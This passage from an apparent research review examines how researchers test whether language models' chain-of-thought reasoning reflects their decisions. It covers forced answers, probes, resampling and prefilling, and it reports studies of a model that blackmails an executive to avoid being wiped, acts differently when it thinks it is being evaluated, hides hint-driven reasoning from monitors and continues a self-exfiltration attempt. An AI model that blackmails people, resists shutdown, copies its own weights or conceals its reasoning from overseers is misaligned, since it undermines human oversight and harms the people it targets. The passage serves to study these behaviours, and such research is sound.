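The researchers repeated the MMLU experiment on four smaller models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained to imitate R1's reasoning. In the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models, the probes predicted the final answer better than forced answers did, and their lead grew as the reasoning went on. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, the two methods were about equally accurate at first, but the forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the chain.

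A decline like this is hard to explain by a change in the model's preferred answer. The later a chain is cut, the more of the reasoning behind the final answer it contains, so the forced answer should match the final one more often. Boppana and colleagues suggest that the off-policy cue partly causes the decline, because small models may respond poorly when their reasoning is ended abruptly. For the 14-billion-parameter model, they also suggest that the cue may make the answer depend too heavily on the step the reasoning had reached. If the model was examining option C, for example, it might answer C even though it would eventually have rejected it.

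The cue can't alter the activations before it, so the information the probe found there was still available when the model gave its forced answer. The failure must have come later, when the model turned that information into a letter. A wrong forced answer is therefore weak evidence that a model has not yet settled on the right one.

However, the comparison favours the probe in one respect, because Boppana and colleagues trained it on thousands of examples to predict this model's final answers, while forcing an answer involved no such training. Even so, when the two methods disagreed early in R1's reasoning on MMLU, the forced answer was right more often.

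### Reading a decision or creating one

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the model has so far written only "Let me consider each option." A forced answer at this point will probably be Canberra. The model may have settled on Canberra before the cue to answer, or it may have retrieved the name only while processing the cue, as it could have done at any time after seeing the question. The forced answer is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show which one occurred.

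Early recovery of the answer therefore shows that the answer was *available*. The stronger claim that the model was *committed* means that further reasoning would have led to the same answer almost every time. A still stronger claim is that the model had represented the answer as its decision before it was cued to answer.

Processing a short cue involves little extra computation, which limits what the model can work out while reading it. Lanham and colleagues replaced whole chains of thought with strings of dots, some as long as the longest chain, and their model's accuracy did not rise, so the extra positions apparently did not replace written reasoning. An early correct answer is therefore much better evidence that the preceding text contributed something when the model can't answer the question without reasoning.

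The forced answer should first be compared with A₀, the answer the model gives to the same cue without any reasoning. If A₀ is already B, finding B again after five steps gives no information about those steps. If A₀ is wrong and the answer becomes right at step five and stays right, the reasoning has probably helped. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports a case of this second kind. Among trials that ended with the correct answer, stopping after the first step gave that answer less than 5% of the time, and accuracy rose gradually.

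Even this baseline can be unreliable, because a model may reason when asked not to. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) therefore separates a requested baseline, which asks for the answer alone, from a forced one, which opens the answer box and allows at most 16 more tokens. Poor formatting can also distort a baseline. When Swaroop and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B for direct answers to StrategyQA's yes/no questions, it got only 40% right, which is worse than guessing, probably in part because of how it formatted some replies.

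### What a probe adds

A probe avoids the off-policy cue, but it doesn't establish whether the model has already decided on an answer either. Researchers train it to predict the final answer from anything useful in the activations, which could be a decision or a representation of the question from which the model will later work out its answer. Boppana and colleagues' best probes for R1 did much better than chance while the model was still processing the question, before it began reasoning. This result is equally consistent with an early decision and with the model having recognised a familiar fact but not yet used it.

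Mendi and Bent added a control, a classifier given only the words of the prompt. They scored each predictor by how often it ranked a randomly chosen "speak" case above a "stay silent" case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Before the reasoning, a probe on Qwen3-8B's activations scored 0.664, barely better than the text classifier's 0.631. The probe's score was still at that level three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, then rose to 0.976 at the end. For a version of the model trained to decide without reasoning, the probe scored 0.997 at the prompt, so a decision made that early would have been easy to detect.

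The late rise suggests that the first model decided near the end, although by then the probe could also have been detecting a conclusion the model had just written. The result may also depend on the kind of input. The probe found a modest early signal that the text alone did not explain when it was run on full conversations rather than short reconstructed ones.

For their main measure in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) converted the activations at the end of each step directly into word probabilities, without a cue or a trained probe. They then checked whether the correct answer's probability had reached 0.3. Across nine models and seven benchmarks, this signal agreed with whether the text had stated the answer at only 62% of steps. In the most common type of mismatch, 58% of the cases they detected, the signal barely changed during a step while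 the text continued to look like reasoning.

Li and colleagues then used truncation to test whether such steps mattered. Accuracy was 7.8 points higher when they cut a chain at one of these steps than when they cut the same chain at a random step. This is good evidence that many of these steps were unnecessary for the answer. Still, an early signal does not mean that reasoning as a whole was useless. In the five models they also ran without reasoning, reasoning tended to raise accuracy most on the benchmarks with the poorest agreement, although this pattern depended heavily on one planning benchmark.

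### Changing the cue and waiting for a natural stop

Researchers can also vary the cue. If the model gives the same answer after several quite different wordings, no single wording is likely to be responsible for it. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) uses two cues. One sends the partial reasoning in a new request with thinking switched off and demands an immediate answer. The other closes the model's own reasoning and supplies the word "Answer:". The first changes the context much more, because the model receives its reasoning as text from a user.

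The amount of text the model can write after the cue also matters. *OS-Pruner* (2026) found that some models, when stopped very early and allowed to answer freely, kept reasoning in the answer section, but GPT-OSS-20B gave only a final answer when told to. If a model reasons further before answering correctly, its answer is little evidence of what it had concluded before the cut. Limiting the answer to one token prevents this further reasoning, but it also makes the situation more unusual for a model that would normally explain its answer.

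A more direct check is to run the model many times from the same prefix and count how often it ends its reasoning there unprompted. If it does so in 3% of 1,000 rollouts, the researcher has about 30 natural answers to compare with the forced one. If it never does, the forced answer comes from a situation the model would hardly ever reach on its own.

The other 970 rollouts test whether the model had committed to an answer. Suppose the forced answer is B with 95% probability. If 95% of the continued rollouts also end in B, later reasoning seldom changes the answer. If only 60% do, the model was not committed to B, despite the forced answer's high probability. Similarly, in Alex's case, a cue such as "My decision on whether to threaten Kyle is" might produce "no" nearly every time at a point from which 30% of rollouts end in blackmail. A safety evaluator who relied on the forced answer would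 then badly underestimate the risk.

The drawback is cost. Boppana and colleagues note that resampling can be prohibitively expensive with very large models or long chains.

### When the answer is the same without reasoning

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) forced their 32-billion-parameter forecaster to predict world events, such as where a court hearing will take place. The model usually reads a handful of news articles, reasons, and gives a short answer with a confidence level. To force an answer, they inserted an empty reasoning block and opened the answer field. They ran each question ten times this way and ten times with normal reasoning.

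The forced answer matched the most common free answer on 67% of questions in the main test set, and on 64% and 56% in two sets from other sources. The model's stated confidence was very similar with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points in the main set. When the forced answer was wrong, the model corrected it after reasoning in 4% of cases and settled on the same wrong answer in 72%.

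Whether 67% is high depends on how often free answers agree with one another. Sarfati and colleagues measured this for a smaller model from the same family and found that the share of answers matching the model's most common answer fell from 66% at the lowest sampling temperature to 30% at the highest. By that standard, the forced answers agreed with the free ones about as well as could be expected. The comparison is rough because the two models differ in size, and summarising the forced answers over several runs may have raised their agreement with the free ones.

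Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the forecasts are largely fixed before the reasoning begins. Their results show more directly that reasoning rarely led this model to a different answer. The forced and free runs are separate computations from the same articles, so they can reach the same answer even if it wasn't fixed beforehand. When free runs of the same question end in different answers, the prompt alone can't have fixed the outcome.

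For practical purposes, it may be enough that the forced answer matches the one the model would give after reasoning in full. Sarfati and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise, from one forced answer, when the model could skip its reasoning. This saved 30 to 47% of the generated text with no measurable loss of accuracy. Boppana and colleagues stopped R1's reasoning on MMLU once a probe was 95% confident, which saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. Both methods work if the early answer is usually right, even if the model had not made a decision before the cut.

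### When breaking the format changes the answer

When cutting the reasoning short changes a model's answer, the change can also be misread as evidence that the answer depended on what the reasoning said. In Mendi and Bent's experiment, Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off chose to speak at almost every moment in the conversations, including 98.9% of those when it should have stayed silent. With reasoning on, that figure fell to 23.2%. Anything that disrupts the reasoning block might therefore push the model back towards speaking, whatever the reasoning said.

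Cutting the reasoning in half changed 27.7% of the model's decisions, but when Mendi and Bent replaced the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length, 40.3% changed. Nearly all the changes were towards speaking, as we would expect if the model were reverting to how it behaves without reasoning. The 27.7% may therefore not mean that more than a quarter of the decisions depended on the missing half.

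Mendi and Bent treat the 12.6-percentage-point difference as the effect of the reasoning's content. Some decisions that changed with filler stayed the same when half the reasoning remained. The difference is a much better estimate than the raw rate, and it is too large to be chance. But filler is also less like the model's usual writing than half of its own reasoning is, and some of the extra changes may be a response to that. A further control could replace the reasoning with a passage the model wrote about another conversation, which would keep its usual style but remove the relevant content.

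The same problem arises when truncation is used in training. Mendi and Bent gave a model extra reward when its decision after full reasoning differed from its decision after truncated reasoning, hoping to make the reasoning matter more. The extra reward did not measurably help. A model can earn it by becoming more sensitive to whether a full block of reasoning is present, without relying more on what the block contains.

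### Forced answers as a training target

Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, use forced answers for the opposite purpose, to train models to stop once further reasoning is unnecessary. They test every prefix of a chain and define the commitment point c as the first step after which the forced answer is correct:

c = min{t : F(x, y₁, …, yₜ) = a*}

Here x is the question, y₁, …, yₜ are the first t steps, F gives the forced answer, a* is the correct answer, and c is the first step after which the forced answer is correct. In a chain of T steps, the share counted as performative is (T − c) / (T − 1). If a ten-step chain first yields the correct answer after step four, the share is 6/9, or about 67%.

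Running this test throughout training would be slow, so Parekh and Goyal run it once to label the steps, then train a probe to recognise those that come after the commitment point. During reinforcement learning, a chain gets no reward if the probe scores it as too performative, even if its answer is correct. The model being trained never receives the forced-answer cue, and the probe reads activations from a separate, frozen copy of the original model.

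On competitive programming problems, the share of chains the probe flagged fell from 26.7% to 7.6%. Another language model, which saw only the text, rated 73% of the new chains as faithful, up from 49%. Penalising length alone made the chains shorter but raised the flagged share to 37.4%. The gain was smaller in a tool-use task, where the average share of flagged planning blocks fell from 52.7% to 46.8%. Arithmetic and MMLU questions had little performative reasoning to remove.

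Parekh and Goyal acknowledge that the commitment point only marks when a correct answer can be extracted. The definition doesn't require the answer to stay correct afterwards. On a four-option question, an uninformed guess is right a quarter of the time, and if the guess after the first step is right, the method labels everything that follows as performative. It also labels a check as performative if the check could have caught an error but found none. A model trained against such labels may learn to check its work less.

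In the programming experiment, accuracy at the best point during training was 37% with the filter and 30% without it. In the final test, it was 18.3% with the filter and 21.4% without it, a difference of about four problems out of 131. Parekh and Goyal trained only one model per condition, so neither difference is strong evidence about how the filter affects accuracy.

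## Editing a chain of thought compared with resampling it

A forced answer shows what a model would answer if it stopped reasoning at that point, but not how much an early step matters when the model goes on reasoning. Suppose a model chooses a method in the fifth sentence of a solution and completes the calculation in the fortieth. Forced answers stay wrong until the fortieth sentence, so only the calculation seems to matter, even though everything after the fifth sentence followed from the choice of method. To measure the effect of that choice, a researcher has to change it and let the model finish its reasoning.

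Researchers can change a step in a chain of thought by inserting a sentence written by hand or copied from another chain. Alternatively, they can resample from just before the step and keep the continuations whose next sentence has the meaning they want.

### Counterfactual importance

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used resampling to find which sentences matter in mathematical reasoning. They chose ten hard problems that a 14-billion-parameter model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect chain for each. The chains averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence Sᵢ, they compared 100 rollouts that kept it with 100 that started just before it, where the model wrote a new sentence Tᵢ instead.

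The model often writes almost the same sentence again, and such rollouts reveal little about what the sentence does. Bogdan and colleagues therefore count only replacements that differ in meaning:

importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ]

Here p(A) is the distribution of final answers when Sᵢ stays, and p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) is the distribution when a dissimilar sentence replaces it. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ more. If 50% of rollouts end in blackmail when the sentence stays and 20% when it is replaced, the divergence is about 0.19, using natural logarithms. The researchers turn each sentence into a vector with an embedding model and count two sentences as dissimilar if the cosine similarity of their vectors is below the median for all pairs in the data.

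By this measure, the most important sentences were those that set out a plan or expressed uncertainty, including those that went back on an earlier step. When Bogdan and colleagues forced answers instead, calculations caused the largest shifts. A problem about the number of binary digits in the base-16 number 66666 shows why the two methods disagree. The model first works toward 20, counting four bits for each of the five base-16 digits, although the leading 6 needs only three. Between the sixth and twelfth sentences, the share of rollouts that reach the right answer, 19, steadily falls. In the thirteenth, the model starts to convert the number to decimal, and the share rises sharply. Forcing an answer at that point doesn't reveal this change, because the model has only begun the conversion.

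Bogdan and colleagues also compared resampling with an intervention inside the network. They blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how much the token probabilities in each later sentence changed. They acknowledge that this may put the model into an unfamiliar state, so they checked the results against resampling. The two methods agreed in direction for 19 of the 20 chains, but the average rank correlation was only 0.20. It rose to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected because blocking attention targets direct effects, while resampling also includes the effects of everything the sentence leads the model to write in between.

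### Content that comes back

Removing a sentence may change little because the model restates the idea a few lines later. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) altered single reasoning steps in four ways, including deletion and paraphrase, and left the rest of the chain in place. The four interventions had highly correlated outcomes. The paper attributes this to redundancy, since a model that loses one step can recover the answer from the others.

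Macar and colleagues remove an idea repeatedly and count how often it returns. Suppose Alex writes that Kyle's affair gives it leverage. The researcher cuts the chain of thought just before that sentence, regenerates the rest, and finds the new sentence most similar to the original. If the similarity exceeds the median, the idea counts as having returned, and the researcher cuts again at that point. The *resilience* of a sentence is the number of times its content returns before a removal eliminates it, up to a fixed maximum. If the leverage idea returns after the first two removals but not the third, its resilience is two.

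The same procedure gives a stricter measure of importance, which Macar and colleagues call counterfactual++ importance. It uses only rollouts in which the content is absent from the whole of the remaining chain:

importance++(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for all j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) ]

They applied both measures to Alex's scenario, using 20 chains that ended in blackmail from each of their four models. Another language model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from acceptance of the wipe to explicit blackmail. All types of sentence were about equally important by the basic measure, but sentences that formulate a plan, such as a decision to email Kyle and threaten to expose the affair, stood out as more important by the stricter one.

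Part of this contrast may come from how the stricter measure is defined. If the sentence is a plan to threaten Kyle, the measure keeps only rollouts in which Alex never wrote anything similar again, and few of those are likely to end in a threat. Removing every sentence about survival doesn't rule out blackmail in the same way. The measure also selects rollouts by what happened after the cut, so some other change in the rollout may have caused both the idea's absence and the peaceful ending.

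Resilience also depends on a sentence's wording and position. With the similarity threshold at the median, an arbitrary pair of sentences counts as similar half the time. A sentence with phrasing common in the scenario will seem to reappear more often than an unusual one, even if the idea behind it plays no larger part. A sentence near the end of the chain has less text after it in which its content could reappear.

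### Inserted sentences against resampled ones

Macar and colleagues then compared off-policy and on-policy ways of changing a step. They tried to deter Alex with sentences that express doubt, raise an ethical concern, mention consequences, suggest an alternative, call for a pause or question the approach. The off-policy sentences were handwritten or taken from other models' chains or from the same model's chains in a different context. For the on-policy version, they resampled at the same point and used sentence embeddings to select sentences with the intended meaning. They intervened at the five most important positions in each chain, and random positions gave similar results. A second scenario tested whistleblowing.

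The effects of off-policy sentences on the final outcome clustered near zero. Resampled sentences had much larger effects. For some targets they eliminated blackmail or whistleblowing altogether, though reductions this large were not typical.

The researchers also looked at what happened immediately after each sentence. A judge compared the 128 characters before the sentence with the 128 after it, and recorded whether the model ignored the sentence, acknowledged it but carried on, or shifted its plan. The table shows how often the model ignored the sentence and how often it shifted its plan, as percentages of cases, and includes results for a set of mathematics problems.

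| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan shift | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan shift | Mathematics: no effect | Mathematics: plan shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | 26.1 | 64.2 | 25.7 | 70.5 | 24.2 | 49.9 |
| Handwritten | 24.5 | 64.7 | 14.0 | 78.5 | 9.2 | 64.7 |
| Same model, other context | 27.6 | 62.0 | 17.8 | 77.8 | 22.5 | 48.6 |
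| Resampled | 11.4 | 67.4 | 7.1 | 87.4 | 32.3 | 55.1 |

In the blackmail scenario, off-policy sentences shifted the plan in 62% to 65% of cases and resampled ones in 67%, a far smaller gap than the one in final outcomes. Most of the off-policy sentences apparently did change what Alex wrote next, but the change didn't last. If they had failed because the model ignored them, they should have shifted the plan much less often.

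A plan can also shift and still be dangerous. After a handwritten sentence about whether this was really the right approach, Alex turned from the question of Kyle's passcode to the idea of telling Thomas, the chief executive, about Kyle's behaviour, so that the firm would remove Kyle before the wipe. The judge counted this as a plan shift, although Alex was still using the affair to stop the wipe. A 128-character window holds only a sentence or two, which is too short to show where the new plan leads. Following the shifted rollouts to the end would show how many still resulted in blackmail.

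In slides for a 2026 conference talk, Macar and colleagues explain the weak results by error correction, in which a model ignores or overwrites a sentence that reads as "not me" or "not relevant". Sentences that the same model had written in another context had no more effect than handwritten ones. Since the model's own sentences are unlikely to seem foreign in style, this suggests the second explanation, lack of relevance. In a further experiment, an AI agent with access to the model's token probabilities wrote the insertions. These still had less effect than resampled sentences, so making a sentence probable word by word was not enough to match resampling. Neither test measures whether the model recognises edited reasoning, which researchers study with prefilled text.

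But the resampled sentences may also owe some of their effect to their content. In one case, Alex had been speculating that Kyle's lover might have the passcode, and the resampled doubt was "However, that's speculative", which identifies a specific weakness in the preceding idea. The filter also classified the off-policy insertion "But I'm not sure" as doubt, but that sentence could follow almost anything. A useful control would be a handwritten sentence that makes the same objection as the resampled one in different words. If it worked as well as the resampled one, the advantage would come from the content, and a careful experimenter could reproduce it without resampling.

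The mathematics results fit this reading fairly well. Handwritten sentences shifted the plan more often than resampled ones and had no local effect in only 9.2% of cases, compared with 32.3% for resampled sentences. However, the local effect was stronger on average for resampled sentences, at 3.84 out of 5 compared with about 3.5 for the rest. Macar and colleagues suggest that a correction in mathematics depends less on its context than a change of strategy does. For example, "Check that multiplication" makes sense in almost any calculation, while a useful objection to Alex's plan has to refer to the plan.

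In decision-making scenarios, at least, the comparison bears out the earlier doubts about null results from handwritten edits.

### From a written sentence to a motive

In the study's best-known result, self-preservation sentences such as "My primary goal is survival" had the lowest resilience in all four models. Their content disappeared after about one to four interventions. Their counterfactual++ importance was about 0.001 to 0.003. If half of the rollouts ended in blackmail and there were only two possible outcomes, a divergence of that size would correspond to a change of roughly two to four percentage points in the blackmail rate. Inserting such sentences, whether off-policy or resampled, also had almost no effect. Macar and colleagues conclude that these statements are more like rationalisations after the fact than causes of the blackmail.

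This is fairly strong evidence about the sentences but much weaker evidence about the motive, because a model might act to avoid the wipe without writing that it wants to. When a researcher deletes a sentence about survival, the emails announcing the wipe remain in the prompt, so the later reasoning can still draw on them. Macar and colleagues accept that their measures can't settle whether self-preservation is at work inside the model. They consider the result suggestive, though, because a model that reasons about a complex situation often has to write down its goals to compute with them. That argument works best for intermediate results that appear nowhere else, but Alex can read about the wipe in the emails at any time.

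Experiments on awareness of being tested show that a model's internal state can keep influencing its output after the words expressing that state are removed. A researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute studied a language model that other researchers trained on documents claiming that evaluators like Python type hints, which are notes in code about the kind of data a variable holds. The model used type hints in about 70% of responses when the prompt stated that it was being evaluated, and in 12% when the prompt stated that it was in real use. When the model reasoned first, the entire increase occurred in responses that explicitly mentioned the evaluation.

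That pattern suggests that the written thought causes the behaviour. The researcher then took responses that mentioned the evaluation and resampled them up to 20 times, until the mention disappeared. If the behaviour had depended on the mention, the rate of type hints should have fallen to around 10%, but it stayed near half. A model told to answer without reasoning used type hints only about 25% of the time, so the resampled reasoning probably still carried some of the influence. The researcher suggests remarks about professional coding standards as one possible route. The experiment was small, and the results depended heavily on the wording of the prompts.

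Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, found the same separation, with very different effect sizes. Resampling removed every detectable mention of evaluation, but the use of type hints still differed between evaluation and real use by 7.0 percentage points in their main model and 65.3 points in a smaller one. Probes trained on material other than code could still distinguish the two situations from the activations over the text with those mentions removed.

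These models learned an unusual habit in training, so they show that inferring a motive from a sentence can fail, but not that it fails for Alex. Anthropic researchers have more direct evidence about blackmail. They report that internal representations of emotion concepts causally influence how often Claude resorts to it. When they strengthened a representation of desperation, they also saw more cheating on tasks. According to The Decoder, the reasoning in some of these cases looked methodical and calm. This kind of steering is itself off-policy, so it shows that such a state could drive behaviour without leaving a trace in the text, but not how often that happens.

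A simple way to test Alex's motive would be to change the situation instead of the reasoning. The researcher could rewrite the emails so that Alex survives, keep the affair and the conflict with the new strategy, and measure the blackmail rate again. A sharp fall would show that the threat to Alex matters, even if the sentences about it have little effect.

### Moving reasoning to a prompt without the hint

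The opposite problem arises when a model's answer depends on something it never mentions. A model may choose option B more often when told that a professor favours it, yet justify the choice without mentioning the professor. Macar and colleagues used *transplant resampling* to trace how such hints affect answers. They ran a 14-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice questions, 100 times each with a hint towards a wrong answer and 100 times without. They kept 40 questions on which the model chose the hinted answer at least ten percentage points more often with the hint, and for each picked one chain of thought that followed the hint without mentioning it.

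They then cut each chain after every sentence, placed the part before the cut under the same question without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations. Since the new prompt contains no hint, any increase in how often the model gives the hinted answer must come from the transplanted text. This is similar to activation patching, but it transplants written reasoning instead of activations.

The share of rollouts that gave the hinted answer usually rose gradually as the transplanted text grew longer. The rise was also mostly gradual within individual chains, so the trend isn't just an effect of averaging 40 chains that each jumped at a different sentence. The model didn't immediately turn back from the biased reasoning, which suggests that no single step was obviously wrong. "Wait" appeared 30% less often in hinted chains than in unhinted ones. Macar and colleagues call this *nudged reasoning*,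 in which the hint slightly biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider, and the effects add up. A monitor looking for a false statement might therefore not find one.

Macar and colleagues contrast this with post-hoc reasoning, but the transplant doesn't separate the two very well. A model that has already settled on B can also build the case for it step by step, and a model reading that text would move toward B just as gradually. The experiment measures how the text affects a model that reads it without the hint, not how the hinted model arrived at its answer. Macar and colleagues also point out that hints fail to change the answer more than 80% of the time, which fits a weak bias better than a settled decision.

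A follow-up on a personal website, *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, gave the same chains to two smaller models. The original model chose the hinted answer 30% of the time with no transplanted text and 99% of the time with the whole chain. The rate rose from 29% to 93% in a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the same teacher, and from 31% to 77% in Qwen3-1.7B, which was trained differently. The published data contained duplicates, leaving 38 distinct questions.

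The follow-up added a control in which it transplanted chains that the large model had written without a hint and that led to the correct answer. These worked about as well, raising the rate of correct answers from 33% to 91% in the first small model and from 36% to 84% in Qwen3. Both models largely followed whatever reasoning they were given. Qwen3 resisted the hinted reasoning on 7 of 35 questions, where it had almost never chosen the hinted answer by itself. It resisted the correct reasoning on 6 others, where it had rarely given the correct answer by itself. Its resistance therefore seems to reflect the answer it already favoured more than any ability to spot biased reasoning.

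The end of each curve is also less informative than the middle, because a complete chain normally includes its conclusion. A model whose context ends with "so the answer is B" may answer B regardless of the argument.

### Inserted errors and the place of the answer

The same difficulty affects a popular test of whether a model relies on its reasoning. Researchers insert an error into one part of a chain of thought and measure how far accuracy falls. A large drop is supposed to show that the model depended on the altered steps. Lanham and colleagues used a version of this test alongside truncation.

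*The Last Word Often Wins* shows that the drop in accuracy can depend on where the chain states its answer. It used worked solutions to grade-school arithmetic problems, which usually end with a line such as "The answer is 24." Corrupting the last third of these solutions lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 76 percentage points. When the solutions had no answer line but kept all the reasoning, the same corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points. On another set of problems, where the final steps didn't state the answer, the large drop, 77 points, came from errors in the first third instead.

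A second test left the reasoning correct and changed only the final line to a wrong answer. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters followed the wrong line in 63% to 100% of cases, a 14-billion-parameter model in 30%, and a 32-billion-parameter model in about 1%, so the problem may be minor in large models. The test also concerns how a model reads a finished chain that someone else wrote. The same paper found that models rarely settled on their answer early when they wrote the reasoning themselves, so copying the last line isn't evidence that a model doesn't use its reasoning steps as it writes them.

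The paper recommends checking that the model can't answer from the question alone, recording where the chain states its answer, and testing errors at every position. These checks could change the reading of other results. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, corrupted one step at a time and removed everything after it. To keep the edits plausible, they accepted an arithmetic error only if it raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how surprising it finds a text, by a factor of at most 1.5. They then computed the proportional loss of confidence,

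NLDD = 100 × (LD_clean − LD_corrupt) / |LD_clean|

where LD is the margin between the score of the correct answer and that of the best wrong one, scaled so that models are comparable. The loss peaked 70% to 85% of the way through the chain. Ye and colleagues call this point the reasoning horizon and conclude that later steps contribute little.

In arithmetic, the peak came at the fifth of six steps. The decisive calculation may happen there, but the result may also first appear in the text there, and filtering for plausible wording doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The position of the answer is a weaker explanation for Gemma-2's result on a set of logic problems, 99% of which it solved. Errors in the reasoning made it more confident of the correct answer, with an NLDD of −52.5, so it evidently didn't need those steps.

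Ye and colleagues also kept only problems that the model had answered correctly, a common choice that can affect the score. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, tested it on 1,000 arithmetic tasks for which a program could compute the right answer after each edit. If A is 1 when the model changes its answer appropriately and C is 1 when its original answer was correct, then filtering shifts the average of A by

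Δ = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

The shift was 7.4 percentage points in their main experiment, so the model seemed more responsive to its reasoning than it was across all tasks. Differences in difficulty accounted for 43% of the gap. Macar and colleagues' importance scores are similarly restricted, since they come only from chains that ended in blackmail. A sentence might matter more or less in chains that ended with a farewell.

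### The limits of resampling

Resampling avoids inserted text, but it takes a lot of computation. Running 100 rollouts for each sentence in a 144-sentence chain requires 14,400 rollouts. If the chain is 4,200 tokens long and the average rollout regenerates half of it, that comes to about 30 million tokens. Macar and colleagues name computation as the main limitation and consider the method better suited to later analysis than to monitoring a model as it runs.

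They cut the cost in a study of how Qwen3-8B screens job applicants by sampling many chains thinly. For each version of a résumé, they generated 500 chains and resampled only once from each sentence. They then grouped similar sentences into 32 clusters per résumé and averaged the change in the probability of a "yes":

Effect(C) = average over sᵢ in C of [ p(yes | s₁, …, sᵢ) − p(yes | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁) ]

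C is a cluster, and s₁, …, sᵢ are the sentences up to and including sᵢ. A remark that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised the rate by up to 7.5 percentage points. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a refusal 99% of the time but had almost no effect of its own, because the earlier reasoning had already determined the outcome. The drawback of the saving is that an average over a cluster can hide sentences that have opposite effects in different chains.

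*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) objects that resampling is also imprecise about what affects what, because the whole later chain changes with each rollout. It adds that the method gives no attributions from one step to another, but Bogdan and colleagues did define one. It is the probability that a given later sentence appears when Sᵢ is kept, minus the probability that it appears when a dissimilar sentence replaces Sᵢ. This measures the total effect, so it can't show whether Sᵢ acted directly or through the steps in between.

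All of these measures rely on a program to detect when two sentences mean the same thing. Embeddings capture topic well, but those of "I should threaten Kyle" and "I should not threaten Kyle" may be close together. A rollout in which Alex rejects the threat could then count as one in which the idea came back. Reading a sample of the sentences the program accepted and rejected as matches would show how often this happens.

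The length allowed for each rollout can also distort the results. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, looked for breakthroughs, the points in a chain after which a model suddenly solves a problem reliably. The usual test is to sample short continuations from successive cuts in the chain and look for a jump in the success rate. But a later cut also leaves less work, so a jump may only mark the point from which the rest of the solution fits within the limit. Bulut therefore compared continuing from a prefix with starting from scratch, using the same total number of tokens. Across 89 problems and two small models, only 1 of 178 cases had a prefix whose value a fresh start couldn't match.

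Continuing from a prefix did better than restarting in all nine cases that allowed an exact comparison, by a median of 31 percentage points. A longer fresh attempt usually reached the same standard, though, so the earlier reasoning mostly saved computation. Bulut began with four continuations per cut. A model with a true success rate of 50% succeeds in at least three of four about 31% of the time, so he added more attempts in ambiguous cases. The concern about length largely disappears if every rollout can run to its natural end.

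The overlap problem also remains, however many rollouts researchers run. If the model never writes a sentence at the point in question, researchers have to write it themselves to study it.

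## Writing words in the model's name and watching what it does next

A chat model receives a conversation as one long text, with markers that show where each turn begins. Prefilling is possible because nothing in that text records who wrote the model's turns.

A model's activations depend only on the tokens, not on who wrote them. The model can therefore detect prefilled text only from its content, such as an unusual phrase, an opinion it doesn't hold or a stray formatting mark. If the model would plausibly have written the same words there, it has no way to detect the insertion.

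### Three places to insert text

Wang and colleagues insert text in three places, and the model starts writing from a different point in each case. Prefilled reasoning stops mid-sentence. Alex's scratchpad might read "Kyle's affair gives me leverage, so the quickest way to stop the wipe would be to", and the model continues reasoning from there before it sends anything. A prefilled answer supplies roughly the first 25 words of the visible reply. An invented earlier turn is complete and followed by a new user message, so the model starts a new turn with a false history in its context.

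Wang and colleagues tried 75 combinations of model and provider, and only 23 reliably continued an unfinished sentence written in the model's name. Some closed models don't accept prefilled reasoning, so the researchers opened a block marked as thinking inside the visible reply, which isn't the same as the hidden reasoning the model would normally produce.

To ask Claude Opus 4 about its goals, Anthropic prefilled the start of the model's reasoning with text that encouraged honest reflection, according to the model's 2025 system card. Early versions of the model claimed goals that ranged from silly to malicious, including ending human civilisation. The final version usually stated harmless goals, and the exceptions looked like one-off inventions. A goal that appears under one prefill is weak evidence of a hidden aim, because the model may be writing the kind of confession the prefill suggests.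 The same goal appearing under many different prefills would be stronger evidence.

### Starting a plan and continuing one

Evaluators use prefills to reach rare situations, such as the middle of a misaligned plan. The system card for Claude Opus 4 shows why a model can behave differently there than at the beginning. Anthropic tested whether the model would help with *self-exfiltration*, copying its own weights out of the company's servers. In one scenario, the system prompt stated that the model had already done this without authorisation and was now running on a rented cloud machine, with a file of notes on its earlier efforts. The prompt told it to continue establishing itself there, and the user's message said only "Continue." The model read the notes and followed them without questioning whether it should.

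Once the model believed it had begun such an attempt, it generally continued. It rarely began one, and Anthropic saw only a few cases, mostly when the model was about to be retrained for extremely harmful purposes and an outside service offered to keep a copy safe. Ordinary training had not penalised the continuations much, and Anthropic added specific countermeasures only very late.

The false past in this scenario comes from the system prompt and a file rather than from the model's own turn, so the scenario is not a prefill in the strict sense. It also contains an order to continue, and the model may have carried on because of that order, regardless of who had begun the plan. Anthropic describes the behaviour as excessive deference to a user who is, in this case, a past instance of the model, and reports elsewhere in the card that the model complied too readily with harmful system prompts.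 Running the same scenario with notes supposedly written by another system would help to show whether the plan's apparent origin mattered.

For a plan that the model has to begin by itself, the risk is a product:

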